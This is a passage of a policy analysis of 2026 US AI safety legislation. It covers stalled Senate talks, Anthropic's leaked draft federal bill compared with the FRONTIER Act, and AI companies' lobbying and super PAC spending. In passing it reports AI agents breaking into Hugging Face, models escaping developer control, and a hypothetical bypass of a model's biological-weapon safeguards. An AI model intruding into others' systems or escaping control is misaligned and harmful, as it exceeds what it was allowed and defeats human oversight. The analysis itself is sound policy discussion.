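The two companies disagreed more clearly about how much to demand before accepting a federal law. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that on 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Congress to act before it adjourned, with "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". Lehane's approach risks a weak law that lasts for years, while Anthropic's condition risks no federal law at all, though states could continue to legislate in the meantime.

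### The Senate talks and the state of the bills

When Lehane wrote, Senators Ted Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a separate bill. Gold's sources considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. A researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic had made the talks more urgent by warning that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by 2030.

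The senators discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Anthropic asked California for a similar duty in 2024, but wanted courts to enforce it mainly after a disaster, while the senators' version would let the government check beforehand.

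The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan reported that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz described the bill as dealing with "biological or nuclear threats", a scope that would leave out hacking and loss of control, two of Anthropic's main concerns.

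Agreement soon faded. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, raised concerns about the talks, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, predicted difficulties ahead. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described how Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a rival bill. In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. The last demand ruled out the bargain at the centre of the talks, even with narrow preemption.

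By the end of the month the negotiations had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said the two parties still had not agreed on the bill, so any committee vote would have to wait for the short session after the election. Anthropic's own draft bill leaked in October, while the talks were stalled.

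The House made little more progress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee and that members were already looking ahead to the next Congress, which convenes in January. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

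## The draft federal bill leaked in October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, with the Senate talks stalled, Anthropic was privately showing congressional offices a draft federal AI bill based on its June framework. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

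The draft ran to 37 pages, each marked privileged and confidential in the header. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models for 45 days* (Rijo, 2026) described an unfinished version last edited on 29 September. The findings section was empty, and penalty amounts and some time limits were blank or in brackets. One possible title was the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety (AEGIS) Act. The text named no sponsor and did not mention Anthropic.

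The leaked draft's main provisions were complete enough to compare with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill introduced in July. In June Anthropic had asked for stronger rules than Congress was then considering, but many AI safety advocates concluded that the company was now asking for weaker ones.

### What the draft would do

The draft would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the computing threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. It divides them into two tiers and includes a revenue test of $500 million. The biggest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and have independent evaluators assess their models every 180 days. The Commerce Department would be the regulator.

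Evaluators would register with the department and could certify themselves. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

The government could block a model's release or use only in narrow circumstances. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be:

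- foreseeable and imminent;
- large enough to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people;
- the result of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department could not issue a blocking order itself, but would have to petition a federal court in Washington and make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator had said. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explained that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Courts often give some weight to an agency's technical findings, so this standard would make the department's case harder to win. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. If the court granted the order, the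 first suspension would last 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

The draft would override state laws on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, which make up most of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. States would keep their whistleblower laws, the common law of liability, and their laws on children, civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and companies' use of AI. A family could therefore still sue a developer for damages after an attack, but could not get a state court to suspend the model to prevent another catastrophe.

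### An evaluator finds a biological weapons risk

Suppose a large developer has been selling a model for six months when an independent evaluator finds a way past its safeguards. Without them, the model gives a trained biologist reliable help making a dangerous virus. The evaluator thinks an attack could kill thousands of people, but nobody knows of any group planning one.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have to decide whether this risk was imminent, because only an imminent risk must be reported to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. An evaluator that hoped to keep the developer as a client would have a reason to decide the risk was not imminent.

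If the evaluator did report the risk, the department's staff would have to prepare their own case and take it to court. The developer could argue that an attack wasn't imminent unless there was a known plot. If the judge understood "imminent" in its ordinary sense, the developer might well win, even if it admitted that the model could help someone kill thousands of people.

The model would stay on sale until the judge ruled, unless the developer withdrew it. If the evaluator used its full 72 hours, the department took a week to write its petition, and the court took two more weeks to decide, customers could use the model for 24 days after the discovery. The times for the department and the court are guesses, and both might act faster in an emergency.

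Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But its broader wording, "present or impending", could cover a model that can already help a weapons maker, even if nobody is planning an attack. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model for 45 days with a provisional order, without going to court, and the developer could challenge the order only afterwards. The model could be off the market within four days of the risk being discovered.

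| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's qualifications | Certifies itself and registers with the Commerce Department | Needs a federal licence, which it can lose |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who decides whether to suspend the model | A federal court in Washington | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Standard | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the damage thresholds | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
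| Role of the courts | Decide before any suspension | Review the Secretary's order afterwards |
| First suspension | 45 days | 45 days |

The FRONTIER Act could fail in this example too, because its evaluators may approve a dangerous model if they think its benefits outweigh the risk.

The bills also treat mistakes differently. If the evaluator was wrong about the virus, the FRONTIER Act could cost the developer several weeks of sales before the error was corrected. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer would lose nothing until a judge had examined the evidence. But if the evaluator was right, the extra weeks under the draft would give a terrorist more time to use the model, and an epidemic would be much harder for the public to recover from than a wrongful suspension would be for the developer.

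### The criticism of self-certified evaluators

Charlie Bullock, who had assessed the earlier House draft, predicted in a comment that Hashim quoted that without standards or licences, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He had already complained that developers in Illinois would choose and pay their own auditors. The leaked draft would extend that problem nationwide and to assessments of the models themselves.

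The draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards, even after years of experience. The need to start quickly could justify registration at first, since a licensing system needs agreed standards and Anthropic acknowledged in its June framework that a mature group of evaluators did not yet exist. The draft would also let developers pay evaluators directly, although Anthropic had suggested in June that the money come from the government or a common industry fund.

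Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on X within days of the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his reply. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators.

This would help, because a state like California could reject a lenient or unqualified evaluator. It also implies that somebody needs to set standards. Cimino did not explain why the federal department that registers the evaluators should not set them itself.

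### Whether a court should decide first

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the draft would require the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available.

Calvin was right about the imbalance, though the court would still have to consider the danger. It could grant an order only if it found an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. But even after that finding, the draft would give the judge a reason to refuse the order and no instruction to weigh the possible harm to the public. Courts considering ordinary injunctions usually weigh the harm on both sides.

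Cimino said Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court, with support from an evaluator's assessment, to block a model that had "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". He said courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to stop a model was substantial and open to abuse, but that the standard must not be so high that the government could never use the power when needed. His reply on blocking did not mention the one-sided list of harms.

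The draft's text is narrower than the aim he described. The model in the biological weapons example has dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, but the department could still lose in court if no attack was imminent. An evaluator's assessment would give the department only limited support, because the court would not have to defer to it. Anthropic's June framework would have let the government act if an evaluator found a "significant" risk of catastrophe, but the draft required an imminent risk instead.

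Cimino compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison supported the critics. Under the federal workplace safety law, the Secretary of Labor also has to go to court over an imminent danger, but can get a temporary order without giving the employer notice, so the danger can be stopped before the employer is heard. Mowshowitz also thought ordinary workplace hazards, where one can sensibly weigh harms against benefits, were a poor model for AI risks that might be irreversible.

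He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court soon afterwards. He noted that it had already done this in June, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. But he believed the improvised way it acted had permanently damaged relations with American allies. He took the risk of abuse seriously, but thought a formal power with quick court review would be better than both improvising and Anthropic's draft.

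The Fable 5 order explains why Anthropic would want a judge involved. Hashim thought the draft clearly came from a company that had become focused on protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch". But the FRONTIER Act would also give a developer a hearing and access to the courts. The experience with Fable 5 justifies quick, independent review of a blocking order, but not necessarily review before the order takes effect.

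### What states and other federal agencies could still do

Calvin's most serious charge was that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law. Whether that is true depends on which powers the draft would remove.

The draft would take little away from states immediately, because none of the three state frontier laws lets officials block a model. It would mainly limit what states could do later. If a new model alarmed a state legislature in 2028, the legislature could not pass a law allowing its attorney general to block the model, and a state court could not use its existing powers to suspend the model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

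The federal government could lose more authority. Stanciuc reported that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino said it would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. Both accounts could be true if the ban covered only suspensions for catastrophic risk and left alone powers like the one the Commerce Department used against Fable 5. But officials could use an export rule to stop a model because they feared a catastrophe, and a developer could then argue in court that the ban applied. Anthropic would need to write the exception Cimino described clearly into the bill to settle this.

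He gave a longer defence of preemption, which he said should be narrow, "even scalpel-like". He argued that common federal standards made sense for public disclosure of tests and for incident reporting, and that the draft favoured the states wherever its meaning was unclear. The draft also kept state laws on children, whistleblowers and liability. These protections make it much narrower than the 2025 moratorium.

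Cimino's account of Anthropic's past position is less accurate. He said that since 2024 the company had supported overriding state safety laws only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard". But in June 2025, Amodei was willing to accept preemption in return for a transparency standard without outside audits or blocking power. The stricter condition dates from the June 2026 framework.

His historical examples don't support the draft much either. He cited the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices, both of which override some state law. But a company needs a federal licence to run a nuclear plant and federal approval to sell a high-risk device. In both fields, Congress gave a national regulator far more power than the Commerce Department would have under Anthropic's draft.

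Cimino also argued that Anthropic had to address preemption somehow, because some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any AI safety law that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. This is a fair reason to offer some preemption, but it doesn't explain why a company that wanted strong rules would offer so much before negotiations began. Mowshowitz argued that a draft bill shows lawmakers what its author is asking for and becomes a starting point for bargaining, and that Anthropic had therefore signalled it would accept even less.

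Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough". He said the revision would address evaluator standards and make clear that states should have an important role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down its own models. He did not offer to let states suspend a model themselves.

### The damage thresholds

Some critics thought the threshold of $1 billion in damage, or 50 people dead or seriously injured, was too high. Cimino answered that Anthropic had taken the figures directly from California law, and that a developer could still be liable for smaller harms. But he also thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

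The numbers match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to help define the risks that a developer must plan for and report on. Anthropic's draft would also use them to determine when the government could stop a model. A developer can reasonably leave a $900 million cyberattack out of a plan for the worst disasters, but it is harder to see why officials who expect such an attack should be unable to block the model that makes it possible. SB 53 also covers any foreseeable and material risk, whereas the draft requires the risk to be imminent before the government can intervene.

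Mowshowitz accepted that the thresholds had always been a compromise between worried advocates, who wanted them lower, and industry, which wanted them higher. He thought the balance of power had changed, partly because there were now real examples to argue from, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A similar break-in would not meet the draft's thresholds unless it threatened much greater damage. That might be the right result for a small break-in, but an agent that repeatedly breaks into other companies' systems may be a warning of something worse.

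### The lack of a power to update the rules

The draft would not let the Commerce Department decide what counts as a safe model or set standards for evaluators. Because states could no longer legislate on these matters either, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim called this indefensible for a company that expects rapid AI progress. Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help, might arrive the following year.

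Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on outside audits of AI companies, said that a Congress that preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that "can evolve in time". Congress could meet her objection by passing rules no stricter than Anthropic's draft and letting an agency revise them as tests improve.

The last of the four criticisms Cimino addressed was about updates. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the draft's other problems. He had also said that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted in law, partly because ideas about slowing AI development were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become legislation.

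A later proposal would not solve the problem Purser identified. If Congress passed the draft first, state rules would disappear at once, and the improvements would need another act of Congress. In the two years after SB 1047's defeat, Congress had passed no law on frontier safety.

Anthropic had taken the critics' side on this question before. When it endorsed SB 53, it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, and in its June framework it proposed that an agency review every year which developers the law covered. Fixed rules protect a company from hostile officials, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection by October, but an agency could update testing standards through a public process without gaining the power to target a single company.

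### Where the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act

Hashim praised the rules on developers' security in Anthropic's bill. He also praised its provisions for two dangers that the FRONTIER Act handled less well: AI systems escaping the environments meant to contain them, and the automation of AI research. But he concluded that the draft took one step forward and "two massive steps back".

These improvements may matter more than that suggests. If a foreign government steals a model, an American order to stop selling it would not affect the stolen copy, so good security may prevent harm that a power to block models could not. A developer might also use an AI system for research long before releasing it, and problems inside the company could do damage before there is a release to block. The draft's lower computing threshold also helps if, as Anthropic expects, dangerous models become cheaper to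 train.

Obernolte and Trahan could add Anthropic's security provisions to their bill and keep the Secretary's power to suspend a model, without adopting the draft's weaker rules on evaluators or blocking.

Hashim also objected to the draft's timing. Obernolte and Trahan had written their bill before that summer's AI incidents and before AI company employees began warning publicly of disaster. He thought that by October strict rules had more political support and stronger state laws were close, so a weak federal law passed then could prevent better ones.

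### Amodei's account of the draft

On 7 December, Amodei posted a long statement on X in reply to a critic who had questioned Anthropic's record on regulation. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, contains the full statement in translation.

Amodei wrote that some congressional offices had asked Anthropic to turn its framework into legislative language. He told his staff to do so because he wanted to show that the company was serious and not just posturing. The text covered only part of what Anthropic wanted and was not meant as even a first draft of a complete AI safety law. Another part of the policy team was working on his proposals for slowing AI development.

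Anthropic's CEO admitted that the company should not have packaged the language to look like a finished bill and that the text was too broad on preemption. He said he had not read it himself because it was not part of a major campaign to pass a law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* quoted him as saying the team had exceeded its task, but in the full statement he took responsibility for the errors.

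He contrasted this with his work on SB 1047 in 2024, when he spent hours a day for several weeks on the bill, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called Newsom to repeat the company's position after its second letter. He wrote that if Anthropic had been trying to pass the leaked text, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with members of Congress.

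The blank sections support his claim that the draft was unfinished. But the offices that received it were working on AI legislation and could have copied its language into a bill whether or not Anthropic's chief executive had read it, so Mowshowitz's point about bargaining still applies. It is also surprising that the chief executive did not check the preemption clauses, since he had publicly opposed Congress on preemption a year earlier.

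Amodei insisted that Anthropic advocated the same positions in private as in its published frameworks and essays. The draft is evidence against this, even if the difference was unintentional. He conceded that the draft's preemption was too broad. The draft also required a catastrophe to be imminent before an agency could act, which the June framework did not.

His broader defence was that Anthropic had always pursued the strongest bill it thought could pass. He said the company had written a stronger early draft that contributed to SB 53, but that lawmakers had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. He said SB 53 had then allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. This is his account of negotiations that mostly took place in private. Anthropic's support for the evaluations in Massachusetts is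 consistent with it. The October draft is harder to reconcile with it, because a stronger bill with sponsors from both parties was already before the House.

Amodei also defended using courts to block models. He argued that an agency with unlimited discretion may never develop a disciplined process and may approve things too easily, while one that must justify its decisions to a court tends to be more rigorous. This may be true of some agencies, though he named none. But an agency that expects a court to review its order afterwards also has to prepare a good case, so his argument supports the FRONTIER Act's procedure about as well as Anthropic's.

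### What Anthropic has promised to support

Amodei's statement committed Anthropic to supporting the five principles for AI legislation that he had set out a week earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed them as:

- requirements to assess risks;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators who work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
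- control over the pace of frontier development.

In December he described the speed limit as a system of waiting periods, and said the last principle meant controlling the pace by blocking models on safety grounds. He added that federal law should mainly set a floor for state rules, not a ceiling.

That is a substantial change from the October draft and from the June framework, under which Anthropic would have let a strong federal law replace state rules on the subjects it covered. If federal law were only a floor, Massachusetts could require evaluations every four months even if federal law required them only twice a year. Anthropic would presumably also have to seek changes to the FRONTIER Act's preemption of state rules. The word "mainly" allows for exceptions that Amodei did not specify.

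The five principles barely address the procedure for blocking a model, which was the critics' second main complaint, after preemption. Amodei's defence of the courts suggests he has not changed his mind about that procedure.

In October Cimino said that Anthropic planned to update the draft's language on preemption. In December Amodei announced no new text and was unsure whether the company would write any. He thought it might be better to offer members of Congress an informal framework they could use in their own bills. In either case, he said, Anthropic would judge state and federal proposals by how well they matched his principles, then support them or suggest amendments. He promised to take part personally in the coming months, as he had with SB 1047.

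## Lobbying and election spending

Anthropic greatly increased its political spending in the year before Amodei promised to work personally on new legislation. The company spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. By late July it had also given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI rules.

### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every quarter. Anthropic reported $360,000 for the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million for the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Directory's summary of a New York Times article. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that the 2026 figure was Anthropic's highest for any quarter until then. Anthropic spent even more in the next quarter.

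OpenAI's lobbying spending has also grown, from $260,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, to $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* put its 2025 total at just under $3 million. The other annual figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The quarterly figures come from Axios and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

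| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1.2 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million |
| Google (Alphabet in 2025) | $13.1 million | $3.57 million |
| Meta | $26.3 million | $5.99 million |

Meta outspent Anthropic on lobbying by more than eight to one in 2025, but by only about three to one in the spring of 2026. By then Anthropic was spending more than Nvidia, a far larger company that had increased its own lobbying about sevenfold in 2025.

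Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog group POGO, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23 percent more than in the previous one. POGO must count the money differently from the table above, because its figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while their totals in the table add up to only $4.4 million.

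Anthropic's disclosures for the spring list export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, Pentagon procurement, AI in health care and funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme. Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Some of this work had little to do with state AI laws. Anthropic was fighting its exclusion from Pentagon contracts and, in June, trying to get the Commerce Department to lift its restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. So the increase in spending is a poor measure of how hard the company lobbied for regulation.

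The disclosures do not show how a company divides its money between subjects or which clauses it asks for. Lobbyists seeking strict safety standards and lobbyists seeking weak ones can both report that they discussed "AI safety standards". Outsiders could read the wording Anthropic was offering Congress in the autumn only because its draft federal bill leaked.

Federal totals also leave out any money Anthropic spent lobbying state governments on SB 53, the RAISE Act and the bills in Illinois and Massachusetts. States regulate lobbying of their own governments separately.

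### The policy staff

Spending has grown as Anthropic and OpenAI have been opening offices and hiring lobbyists in Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than half of whom worked for Alphabet and Meta. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that clients paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with some of the biggest increases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

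Anthropic has former Biden officials on its staff and former Trump officials on its advisory council. Its board includes Netflix founder Reed Hastings. He and his wife have given more than $20 million to Democrats in recent years, according to the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Republicans who believed Sacks's charge of political bias could point to Hastings as evidence, although the donations were personal.

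### The gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic's largest political expense has been its support for Public First Action, a nonprofit founded by Republican and Democratic strategists. The group is a 501(c)(4), a type of tax-exempt organisation that can lobby freely and take some part in elections. Anthropic gave it $20 million on 12 February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July. Together, the gifts were about six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying from January 2025 through June 2026.

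When it announced the first gift, Anthropic (2026) listed the group's aims:

- rules that let the public see how frontier developers manage risks;
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards";
- export controls on AI chips;
- targeted regulation of the most immediate serious dangers, which it named as biological weapons and cyberattacks made possible by AI.

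Anthropic was now funding Public First, whose condition for federal preemption was stricter than the transparency standard Amodei had accepted in 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published a strict condition of its own. Public First's wording was vaguer than Anthropic's because it did not name the safeguards Congress would have to enact.

Anthropic said it made the donation because AI was improving quickly, there was no prospect of a framework from Congress, and 69 percent of Americans in a recent poll thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. It also said that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political organisations, while few groups were organising support for AI safeguards. It denied that the policies would benefit it as a developer, saying they would bring it more scrutiny. It added that transparency rules should exempt smaller companies.

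By July, Anthropic was using the gift to argue for more than transparency. In its second announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited the thousands of serious software flaws Mythos had found and repeated its June framework's call for independent evaluation and blocking power.

### Whether Anthropic's money went into elections

Public First Action is linked to two super PACs, one for each party, that planned to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on advertisements for or against candidates but may not give them money.

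Early reports described Anthropic's donation to a political group as campaign money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) said the company would spend it "to back U.S. political candidates". The group supported politicians including Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium and was running for governor of Tennessee.

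In July, Anthropic said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First could not use them to influence any candidate's election. The February announcement did not mention this restriction and referred to mobilising "people and politicians", so the journalists' reading was understandable.

The restriction has less effect than it appears to, because the group also had other donors. Suppose it raises $10 million from them and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If Anthropic then pays for the education, the group can spend the whole $10 million on elections without breaking its promise to Anthropic. Under the restriction, other donors must still supply every dollar the group spends on a candidate. By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios'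 *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's February gift made up at most a quarter of that total.

### Leading the Future

Public First's main opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC network that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Like Public First, it has a separate arm for each party.

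The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described the model as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who wanted unwelcome regulations, and giving generously to friendly candidates in both parties. A legislator who saw a colleague attacked might then hesitate to sponsor a bill.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
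|---|---|---|
| Position on state AI laws | Keep them unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | Override them with national rules |
| Prominent donors | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections); Dario Amodei ($1 million) | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman |
| Size of fund | More than $80 million raised by the end of June 2026 | About $100 million at its launch |
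| Spending on Alex Bores | About $15 million for him | More than $8.1 million against him |

The funds are not directly comparable because Public First's total includes money it could not spend on candidates. Leading the Future had a larger plan, to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

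Leading the Future's money was also hard to trace. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis for The Intercept. A watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

Other money went into state elections, which decide who writes the laws that Congress might override. The New York Times reported that Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) described super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate trying to influence the results.

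### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates for Congress, but lets them set up committees that collect voluntary donations from employees. Anthropic has such a committee. Unlike super PACs, these committees can give directly to candidates, but usually no more than $5,000 per candidate for each election. A donation of that size can get a lobbyist into a fundraising dinner, but is far too small to decide a race on which super PACs spend millions.

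Individuals gave larger sums. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that campaigns for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, July 2026). Other employees also gave, but the total is uncertain. *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, found that some outlets counted four donors and others five, with totals ranging from $1.26 million to $2.2 million.

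The company's restriction on its own gifts does not apply to these donations. Voters may not see much difference between money from Anthropic and money from the chief executive who sets its policy. Still, employees have their own political views, and many joined because they were worried about AI. The $64,000 that employees gave to state campaigns in Massachusetts during the negotiations over outside evaluations could likewise reflect either the company's interests or their own views.

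### Alex Bores's campaign for Congress

The two networks fought their most expensive contest in Manhattan, where state Assembly member Alex Bores was seeking the Democratic nomination for New York's 12th congressional district. Bores was an obvious target for Leading the Future because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described the super PACs backed by OpenAI's president and investors as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

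By 19 February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores. Public First's Democratic arm then entered the race with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Both sides kept raising their spending until the June primary. Sledge calculated from federal records that the two sides spent $21.3 million on Bores, 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all that year's primaries.

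Estimates of each side's spending differ. Stan reported more than $8.1 million in spending against Bores and about $15 million for him, slightly more in total than Sledge found. Earle estimated that groups connected to Anthropic spent $10 million, including $3 million that Public First Action gave to another committee supporting Bores. By any of these estimates, Bores's supporters spent more than Leading the Future.

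Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had kept an author of the RAISE Act out of Congress, and other state legislators will have noticed that sponsoring a frontier AI bill can hurt the sponsor in an election. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network defeated Bores without electing an opponent of regulation. According to Bot Mutiny, Bores thought the money had at least drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

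Bores lost despite $15 million of support. He might have lost even without the attacks, since voters in a crowded, heavily Democratic city had many other reasons to choose between two local legislators.

### The November elections

After the primary, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and the prospect of losing jobs to AI.

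Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Among competitive races, the AI industry spent the most in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent $79 million in total on 68 House and Senate seats nationwide, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

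Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, so the results seem to reflect a bad night for Republicans more than voters' views on preemption. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future did do badly for the money it spent, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

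Anger at data centres probably mattered more in the AI vote than frontier safety. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that night, and Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to them had helped shape key races. Anthropic had welcomed Trump's plans for faster data centre permits the year before, so the vote was not a clear endorsement of its programme.

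Claims about super PACs' win rates also need care. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, broke down Fairshake's success rate of about 92 percent. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She found that the AI super PACs had a similar record. They lost no safe races, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

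Donations to safe candidates do not change anyone's chances of winning, but they still have a purpose, because a member of Congress who expects to be re-elected will vote on preemption and may remember who helped. Election results do not measure this kind of influence.

### Buying influence, and being outspent

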